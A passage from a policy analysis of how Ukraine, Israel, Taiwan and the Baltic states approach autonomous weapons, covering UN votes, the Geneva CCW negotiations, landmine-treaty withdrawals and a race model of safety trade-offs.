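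Lebanon is a more surprising exception, because it joined the ban in 2026 despite conflict on its own territory. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised its courage in joining. Israel, which has been fighting in Lebanon, is not a member and so is not bound by the ban. Lebanon may have given up little, because Hezbollah does most of the fighting against Israel and the Lebanese army does not depend on mines.

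### Bans that bind only one side

In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine moves to exit anti-personnel landmine ban treaty*, the Ukrainian legislator Kostenko argued for leaving: "We cannot remain constrained by agreements that our adversary ignores." The Baltic governments did not adopt so broad a principle. In its withdrawal notice, Lithuania reaffirmed its commitment to the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, and to the Arms Trade Treaty, although Russia belongs to neither. Lithuania also remains bound, as does Russia, by the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' protocol on mines, which restricts their use but does not ban them.

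Lithuania therefore still accepts some rules that Russia refuses to accept, but it left two treaties that completely banned weapons it thought it might need against an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would be fragile for the same reason if Russia or China stayed outside it, particularly if soldiers came to see such weapons as more useful than mines. Strict exit rules might not solve this problem, because Kolb suggests that they may discourage states from joining treaties, for fear of facing an enemy the treaty doesn't bind.

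The comparison with mines is limited, mainly because governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Baltic states and Ukraine have made no promise about AI like the one they went back on for mines. Their exits show how a threatened government may treat a ban it has come to regret, but are weaker evidence of whether it would accept a narrower rule, such as one that covered attacks on people but not interceptor drones.

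Mines are also much easier to count than software. Inspectors can watch an army blow up its stockpile, and the army then has to buy or build replacements. Latvia had destroyed all its mines by 2010. Lithuania planned to begin official talks on buying or making mines only after its withdrawal took effect, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The treaty therefore continued to limit what both countries could do for some time after they left.

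An army could abandon a ban on autonomous weapons much faster than a ban on landmines. A software update or a change of settings could let a drone attack without the operator's approval it required the day before, and an inspector who examined it before the change would have found nothing wrong. Even if both sides joined the ban, each might suspect the other of keeping a prohibited mode ready. A government that suspects this has much the same reason to cheat or leave as one whose enemy never joined.

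## How these states voted and negotiated on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Since 2023 they have also voted on the subject every year at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so voting yes commits a government to little. A government that abstains or votes no may be worried about what later talks could forbid.

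### The votes in New York

The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, votes on each text in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The last row of the table gives the totals for, against and abstaining.

| State | Assembly, 2023 | Assembly, 2024 | Committee, 2025 | Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes or did not vote |
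| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | No |
| Estonia | Unconfirmed | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Latvia | Unconfirmed | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Lithuania | Unconfirmed | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| All states | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

All five states abstained on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. The United States voted yes, although Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that it had vigorously opposed any mandate for treaty talks in the text. The five were therefore more reserved in the vote than the United States, which had done the most to weaken the resolution.

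In 2025 Israel moved from abstaining to voting no, together with the United States and Russia. Ukraine's position is less clear. The United Nations record of the committee's vote on 6 November 2025 does not list Ukraine as voting yes, voting no or abstaining, though its diplomats voted on a text about Mediterranean security that day. They may have chosen not to take a position. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the six states that voted no and the seven that abstained in the December vote. Ukraine is in neither group, so it either voted yes or again did not vote.

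The committee also voted on individual paragraphs. Latvia and Lithuania supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on three paragraphs, including those about treaty talks and "future negotiations". Estonia supported all three. Israel voted against two and abstained on the third.

Two days earlier, all five states had abstained on a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, which the Baltic states were about to leave. The Baltic governments would no longer endorse a ban they had found too strict, but they supported further work on autonomous weapons, where nobody had yet set the rules.

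In October 2026 governments voted on another resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports seven more yes votes than the committee recorded a year earlier. The total alone does not show whether Ukraine or the Baltic states voted yes.

### Why the Baltic states may have abstained in 2024

None of the Baltic governments seems to have explained its abstention separately. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists a statement by Israel and one that the United States delivered for a group of states, but does not name the group's members. Ukraine or the Baltic states may have belonged to that group.

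One possible explanation is the content of the resolutions. The 2024 text set up consultations in New York, open to all UN members, where no single state could veto the outcome. Some governments may have feared that these would lead to a treaty outside Geneva. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the next resolution did not order more consultations. It only encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the Geneva group to finish its draft.

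Of the 15 states that abstained in December 2024, the three Baltic states, Romania, India and Fiji voted yes in committee the following November. Six others abstained again, Israel voted no, and Ukraine and Syria did not vote. Governments as different as Fiji's and Lithuania's are unlikely to have changed their view of military threats at the same time, so the milder text is a better explanation. The votes on individual paragraphs are also consistent with this, because Latvia and Lithuania accepted more discussion but declined to endorse negotiations.

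The United States went the other way, from yes to no, even though the new text was less demanding. The change of administration in Washington is a more likely reason than the change in the text.

Fear of Russia may have contributed to the abstentions of 2024, but a serious military threat was evidently not enough on its own to make a government withhold its support. Ukraine, the three Baltic states, Poland and Romania, which are all on or near NATO's eastern edge, abstained. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, voted yes. So did Georgia, which Russia invaded in 2008, and South Korea, which has a hostile and heavily armed neighbour.

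### Ukraine's warning to the UN

Ukraine, which says it develops military AI only to defend itself, listed six risks to international peace and security in a 2025 submission to the UN on the subject. The first is that competition in military AI could start a more dangerous arms race, and in particular lead to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention". Two others are that people could lose control of critical military processes by relying too much on AI, and that an enemy could tamper with a system so that it no longer attacks selectively.

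The submission also warns against "hasty integration of underdeveloped AI into weapons systems", especially systems that are bad at identifying targets, because they could kill more civilians. Ukraine runs this risk itself, since it has a ten-day approval procedure and its engineers retrain software within days. But the submission does not mention any test that Ukraine requires, any weapon it has decided not to field, or the attack near Chasiv Yar that a Ukrainian developer later described.

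Another listed risk is that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with built-in AI. Ukraine offers to take part in new global initiatives for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI, but does not ask for a treaty to control that spread. The initiatives could be anything from a binding agreement to another declaration.

### Principles without legal force

Ukraine has been much more willing to support soft law. Ukraine, Israel and the three Baltic states all endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration asks governments to give military AI a clearly defined purpose, test it for that purpose, train the people who use it and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. It also asks for legal reviews and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence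 uses. Israel repeated these two measures in its 2025 submission to the UN.

The declaration doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each strike. A state could endorse it and still use a drone that selects its own targets, if it had tested the drone and judged its use lawful. No one verifies whether the states that endorse the declaration follow it. Ukraine's approval procedure shows the weakness of this arrangement, since its published steps don't include a legal review.

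A second set of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Ukraine supported the Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and the Blueprint for Action from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Israel attended the first summit but did not sign the Call to Action. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries backed the final document, including Ukraine but not the United States or China.

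The Netherlands and South Korea have also brought a resolution to the General Assembly that covers all military AI, including the kind of decision-support systems Israel has used in Gaza. Ukraine co-sponsored the first version in 2024. The second passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel voted against it, along with Russia, the United States, North Korea and Burundi. Neither Ukraine nor any Baltic state opposed it or abstained.

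That resolution requires little of its supporters. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch representative calls this a gradual approach that does not presume "a fixed endpoint". Russia's representative objected even to that, arguing that "responsible use" is a Western concept unknown to the law of war, that AI can make errors less likely, and that critics exaggerate its risks.

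Ukraine's different responses to the two resolutions are the best available evidence of what it wants. It co-sponsored the one that leads to more discussion of principles, and in committee it stayed out of the vote on the one that mentions future negotiations. Its yes vote in 2023 complicates this picture, but that year's resolution mainly asked the secretary-general for a report.

Israel opposed both resolutions in 2025. It also voted against a third, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it. Britain, France, Russia and the United States also voted against the third resolution, so Israel's vote reflects how nuclear powers see their arsenals more than it reflects the war in Gaza.

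### The Geneva draft and its two tiers

Only the talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), could have led directly to binding rules. The convention has 128 members and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations.

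In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair turned the elements into the "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states wanting to negotiate on the basis of this text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were CCW members, or 55 per cent of the membership.

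Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody could use them without such control. These rules might limit a weapon's targets and where and how long it may search.

For the states in this comparison, a treaty of this kind would affect some weapons much more than others:

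| Weapon | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot chose | Mostly unaffected, because a person selected the target |
| Interceptor that destroys attack drones under supervision | Allowed, with limits on targets and area |
| Taiwanese drone that searches for landing ships without a radio link | Disputed, depending on whether limits set before launch count as human control |
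| Drone that attacks every person it detects | Prohibited |

A two-tier treaty would therefore let Ukraine keep most of the drones its units use today. It would restrict Ukraine more if jamming or large swarms later made it impractical for people to select targets. The third row matters most to a state that expects an invasion, because it covers weapons meant to keep working after the enemy has cut communications. Two governments could both accept "meaningful human control" and still disagree about whether such a drone meets that standard. Estonia, for example, already counts "presets" as a way for a person to make the final decision.

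At the last session before the members' main conference, the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the 76 states had supported earlier versions of the draft, and campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened the text during the session.

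### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the following days:

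| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
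| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had given up its demand for a binding protocol. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. The meeting was closed, so this part of the account relies on what delegates told Løvold.

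The removal of the word "negotiate" may not have been the most important loss. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The Geneva decision, by contrast, doesn't mention a convention or a protocol, and it no longer promises that the instrument will prohibit anything. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist explains that members will then decide whether it should be binding. Any member can block that decision too.

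The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument and not the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russia's opposition. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. It will remain only a possibility as long as Russia or the United States is willing to use its veto.

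### What each government sought in Geneva

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that any rules must consider states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Both positions would leave each country's army free to decide how much human control to keep.

The Jerusalem Post names Israel and these two as the large arms producers that opposed binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted. Israel had resisted a new treaty for years before the Hamas attack of October 2023, so the attack cannot be the original reason for its opposition. Its position is consistent with its view that international law does not require human control, and with its interest as an exporter of loitering munitions. The war may have hardened Israel's resistance, since Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in New York, but the United States, its main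 ally, also switched to voting no that year.

Ukraine and the Baltic states were much less visible. Automated Decision Research lists 26 countries that made five or more statements at the experts' session in March 2026, including Israel but not Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. None of the four belonged to the seven-state group that led the push for a binding protocol, and none co-sponsored the 2025 resolution in New York. The accounts of the final night don't attribute any proposal or objection to them either. The Baltic governments may have relied on joint statements by the European Union. Small delegations also often say little, although Austria, New Zealand and Panama are small too and helped lead the campaign for a treaty.

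The CCW's consensus rule gives Russia's neighbours limited protection against being bound by rules that Russia has not accepted. Russia can block any text it dislikes, so the CCW is unlikely to adopt strict rules that Russia has openly rejected. However, members can adopt a protocol by consensus without having to join it, so Russia could let a text pass and then stay outside, as it did with the landmine treaty. A Baltic government could avoid being bound alone by making its own membership conditional on Russia's, but none has publicly proposed this.

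Ukraine also had reasons to stay quiet. Opposing a treaty would put it on Russia's side against many of the European governments that arm it, while supporting one might mean giving up weapons it expects to need within a few years. By saying little, it avoids both problems while its companies continue to develop the technology. Kyiv has not explained its votes or its silence, so this is an inference from them.

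### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan can't vote on these resolutions or join the CCW, because the UN treats the People's Republic as the only representative of China. It therefore can't use a vote to signal restraint, and negotiators in Geneva don't have to consider how a rule would affect Taiwan's defense against an invasion. China abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and it has a veto in the CCW.

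A protocol might also leave Taiwan poorly protected even if China joined it. Beijing would describe a war over the island as an internal conflict, and the CCW lets the drafters of each new protocol decide whether it covers such conflicts. Governments that want the rules to apply in the Taiwan Strait would have to make sure the text covers internal conflicts. Taiwan cannot propose this wording itself, so another state would have to do it.

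Taiwan can still make commitments through its own laws. In 2006 its legislature passed a law regulating anti-personnel mines, although Taiwan could not join the Ottawa Convention, and the army later cleared old minefields on the islands of Kinmen and Matsu. In 2009 Taiwan wrote two UN human rights covenants into domestic law after the UN refused its ratification. A similar law could set limits on autonomous weapons.

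Neither Taiwan's AI Basic Act nor its new drone law contains such a commitment. A public commitment would not oblige China to reciprocate, but it would give Taiwanese engineers a definite requirement to meet before the first large batches of drones arrive.

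## Does the threat of invasion crowd out safety?

Taiwan is at peace but has published no limits on autonomous weapons, and Ukraine began drafting a civilian AI law during a war. Neither case fits a simple version of the crowding-out claim, in which the states in most danger drop the most safeguards. The table groups the Baltic states together because EU and NATO rules give them much in common.

| State | Written rules for military AI | Practice | Civilian AI law | Diplomacy |
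|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Ten-day approval with no published legal review; rule on human verification not public | A person selects or confirms the target in most strikes | Voluntary tools; law on the EU model in drafting | Endorses non-binding principles; abstained in 2024 |
| Israel | Analyst must check each target and an officer must approve it | Officers describe 20-second checks in Gaza in 2023; the army disputes their account | Guidance from each field's regulator | Endorses non-binding principles; opposes binding rules |
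| Taiwan | No public rule on human approval; civilian risk framework excludes the military | Most planned drones not yet delivered | Basic Act in force, with detailed duties to follow | No seat at the UN or in the CCW |
| Baltic states | NATO's non-binding principles; Estonia accepts "presets" as human control | Mostly drone detectors, with some interceptors on trial | EU AI Act | Abstained in 2024, voted yes in 2025; left the landmine treaty |

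Only Ukraine and Israel have used AI widely in combat, so Taiwan and the Baltic states may look more careful simply because they have had fewer chances to make mistakes.

A missing safeguard does not show that the threat of invasion crowded it out, because the government might never have adopted it anyway. Three cases offer stronger evidence. Israeli officers said that the army abandoned existing checks within days or weeks of the Hamas attack. Ukraine's defence ministry shortened its approval procedure because the army needed weapons, though there is no evidence that the longer procedure protected civilians better. The three Baltic governments left the landmine treaty to prepare for an invasion. This is the clearest case, because they gave up a specific ban and explained why, but it concerns mines and not AI.

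### The argument from survival

Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor who calls human-in-the-loop control an illusion, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He expects this will always conflict to some extent with international humanitarian law. AI Frontiers similarly argues that mortal threats give combatants strong incentives to exploit new technology, and describes the result as a race to the bottom in norms.

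Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that Ukraine does not put ethical questions first. She called this "almost an official position" in an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

These are mainly predictions about how states behave. The moral argument is that a government's first duty is to protect its people, and that a safeguard that leads to defeat protects nobody. This could justify fielding a weapon that a state at peace would reject, but it is a much weaker reason for skipping checks that add little delay. If a Ukrainian company takes ten months to bring an interceptor from prototype to combat, a two-week legal review would add about 5 per cent to that time, or nothing if lawyers worked while engineers were testing.

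Longer delays can lead to deaths, as when a good interceptor reaches Ukrainian cities months late. The choice is harder with a drone that attacks vehicles on a road, because rushing it into service may save soldiers but kill civilians, and nobody has published figures for comparing the two.

Supporters of rapid deployment also point out that the enemy is not limiting its own use of military AI. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports that an Nvidia chip steered the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July. Taiwan has similar reasons for concern, because China's defence white paper promoted the "intelligentization" of warfare, with AI central to modernising its army (Stewart and Hinds, *Algorithms of war*, 2023).

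The Cairo Review concludes that banning military AI would be unrealistic, because Russia and other authoritarian states are unlikely to pause, but it also calls for legal and ethical oversight from the start of development. The two positions are compatible, because an unrestrained enemy gives Ukraine a reason to keep a type of weapon, but no reason to test it less. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute treats the Zaporizhzhia strike as a reason for new rules, since it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a drone with no link to an operator.

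### A model of rivals who trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) turns the worry about unrestrained rivals into a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It suggests that the model could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

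Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team values the outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

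- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, while a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives

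*s* = *μ* / (*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. A large *μ* means that skill and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. The following examples use the formula:

| Teams (*n*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
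| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50 per cent if teams know neither, and 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability or if both teams' capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up, and a leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind.

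### Where the model fits a war

Enmity between Russia and Ukraine is extreme. Ukraine may well consider a Russian victory worse than a serious accident with its own weapons, which would put enmity (*e*) above 1. Armstrong and colleagues don't cover that case, but their formula gives a 75 per cent risk of an accident with *e* = 2, two teams and *μ* = 1. Each army also studies the other's captured drones, so both know a good deal about their rival's capability.

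The remedies in *Racing to the Precipice* include building trust, sharing technology and merging rival teams. They are of little use to Ukraine, because it can do these things with Denmark or Lithuania but not with Russia, its main rival.

The model's assumption that precautions always slow a team down fits less well. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objects that developers have to make their systems safe in at least some respects if they are to work in the real world. Weapons also have to be safe in some respects to work.

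A weapon that fails can also harm its own users before anyone else. Bondar said that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She described their insistence on human confirmation as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

In the model, the winning team loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster. An army that mistakenly kills civilians behind enemy lines may lose only one cheap drone, so it has less reason to prevent mistakes that harm only other people than the teams in the model have to prevent a disaster.

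Armies at war also field one version of a system after another rather than working to a single deadline, and can withdraw a bad version before it does much more damage. But the pressure to move quickly returns with each version, since Russian forces may adapt within days. Engineers would find it hard to keep a safeguard that takes a week each time, but might keep one that runs automatically overnight.

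### Allies, Europe and new safeguards

The LessWrong discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model. No authority can regulate both Russia and Ukraine, but Ukraine's allies could partly regulate Ukraine. Droege (2024), the Red Cross's chief legal officer, says in *War and what we make of the law* that states can influence one another by attaching conditions to military aid and arms transfers. European governments could ask for a legal review of any AI weapon they pay for. But they also want Ukraine's battlefield data and experience for their own armies, so they may be reluctant to push hard for one.

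Ukraine seems to have moved closer to its allies' diplomatic position since it abstained in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one. The same list includes China and Iran, so the governments on it evidently have very different intentions. Ukraine's place on the list also doesn't show whether it would join a protocol or what limits it would accept.

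Ukraine's wish to join the EU protects its civilian AI rules better than its military ones. *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*, an opinion piece in the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA, complains that officials are drafting an AI law "by European rules" while the country's most important AI is guiding drones, with no connection between the two efforts. The EU's AI Act does not cover defence, so Ukraine could copy the whole Act and still have no public standard for testing a targeting system.

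The ZN.UA article instead favours a 2023 proposal by Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to invest in technologies that make defence cheaper than attack, such as vaccines and encryption. An interceptor that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million would also qualify. But the article notes that the same recognition software can guide an interceptor to a Shahed or an attack drone to a column of vehicles, so it argues that the law should govern how people use the software. It also argues that the war is a reason to depart from the European model but not to give the state unchecked power, and it calls for firm legal limits on state surveillance.

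Threats from outside can also lead states to adopt safeguards, such as Taiwan's ban on DeepSeek in government and Estonia's law on who may shoot down drones. But most of the new measures in these states, such as Taiwan's checks on drone parts, protect against the enemy rather than against mistakes that harm civilians.

### What the threat does not explain

Danger alone does not determine policy. Ukraine is in the most danger of the six states, but Israel resists international limits more. Israel is militarily stronger than the forces it fights in Gaza, and it opposed a treaty even before the attack of October 2023. Finland and Estonia both border Russia, yet they voted differently on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Norway kept the landmine ban that its Baltic allies left. Taiwan's weapons programme has been slow mainly because of budget disputes.

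The United States is even harder to reconcile with the claim. It faces no threat of invasion, but Løvold describes how it and Russia gradually weakened the proposed negotiating mandate in Geneva. Bot Mutiny reports that Washington suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

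These countries have large arms industries and may want to keep their options open whether or not anyone threatens to invade them. This is consistent with the race model, which assumes only a rival, and the United States has one in China. But if rivalry is enough to make a government cut precautions or avoid rules, then the fact that Ukraine or Taiwan does so does not show that the threat of invasion is the cause.

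A state's opposition to a treaty is also a poor measure of its domestic safety standards. The United States has published more detailed testing requirements for autonomous weapons than Ukraine has, although Ukraine was more open to a protocol. Part of the difficulty of testing is technical and affects every army. Human Rights Watch argues that AI systems are hard to test and evaluate with traditional methods, and that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground.

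The threat of invasion explains how quickly states adopt military AI better than it explains why they lack rules for it. Ukraine would probably not have built so many AI-guided drones so quickly in peacetime. But it might still have had no public rule on human approval, since Taiwan has none after years of preparing for an invasion.

### Whether human approval is already a fiction

Some critics think that arguments over rules for human approval overlook what happens in combat. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop idea was "a nonsensical argument". To illustrate the pressure to defer to the machine, he says that everyone is happy if the operator agrees with the AI and both are right, but that it ultimately changes nothing if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

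That last step is wrong whenever the operator can still stop the strike. An operator who refuses to attack a vehicle full of civilians saves their lives, even if the refusal makes no difference to the war. Hoskins is more convincing about incentives. A commander is likely to notice an operator who lets a real tank escape, but may never hear about one who approves a strike on the wrong car. Over time this could push operators towards approval even without automation bias.

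McAuliffe fears that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians. CFFP's *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses Israel's systems in Gaza, distinguishes keeping a human in the loop from meaningful human control. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described suggest that a human can be in the loop without having meaningful control.

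Red Cross lawyers reject the idea that a desperate war makes the law unrealistic. Droege's article is not about AI, but it answers Hoskins's point about survival. She writes that states and their militaries deliberately shaped the law of armed conflict after two world wars, and that it binds all sides regardless of how a war began or who is at fault. Many of the governments that adopted the Geneva Conventions in 1949 had recently experienced invasion and occupation, so they knew what a war for survival was like when they wrote the rules.

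Droege says the law balances military necessity against humanity: it accepts that armies will kill and destroy, but forbids some acts outright. She adds that it "doesn't set standards for model behavior", so an army should do more than just comply with it. Her argument does not settle how many seconds an operator needs, or whether limits set before launch are enough.

Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, went further on technology when she told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). If Hoskins is right about the pressure on operators, an army should strengthen human control rather than abandon it, by slowing the system down or restricting what it can attack.

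Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told UNITED24 Media that there was "a need, clearly, for clarity". The word "autonomous" is too ambiguous for a drone crew to know what the drone may do after it loses its radio link. Clearer rules would help most before an attack, when commanders still have time to decide which targets a drone may strike without their further approval.

### Taking part in work on general-purpose AI

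General-purpose AI, such as the large models behind chatbots, poses dangers beyond the battlefield. It could help criminals attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and its developers might lose control of it. If fear of invasion crowded out safety in general, we might expect threatened governments to ignore these risks.

Russia's invasion has not kept Ukraine out of international efforts to govern AI. In November 2023 Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Israel and the EU also signed it. Ukraine said in its 2025 submission to the UN that it had also joined the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at that year's Paris summit and co-sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on AI adopted by then. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

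The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the scientific evidence on these risks. Ukraine and Israel each had a representative on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Taiwan and the Baltic states had none, though the EU, which includes the Baltic states, had one.

None of the six was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 to help governments cooperate on testing advanced models. The Baltic states again took part only through the EU. The threat of invasion probably does not explain the others' absence, because South Korea, which has a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, was a founding member. Kenya was also a founding member, so a country did not need a leading AI company to join. Taiwan's absence is probably due to its diplomatic isolation.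 Its AI Evaluation Center tests language models domestically.

Joining these efforts requires very little of a threatened state. The Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement are not binding, and a seat on a scientific panel does not delay drone programs. The Baltic states have accepted stricter obligations through the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but these obligations fall almost entirely on foreign companies.

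Buterin has proposed a stronger measure, which would test these governments' priorities more severely. It would temporarily cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent if advanced AI got out of control. ZN.UA asks who would have the power to make the cut. Ukraine would also need to know whether Russia would lose computing capacity at the same time, because Ukraine's army relies on software to find targets and warn of attacks.
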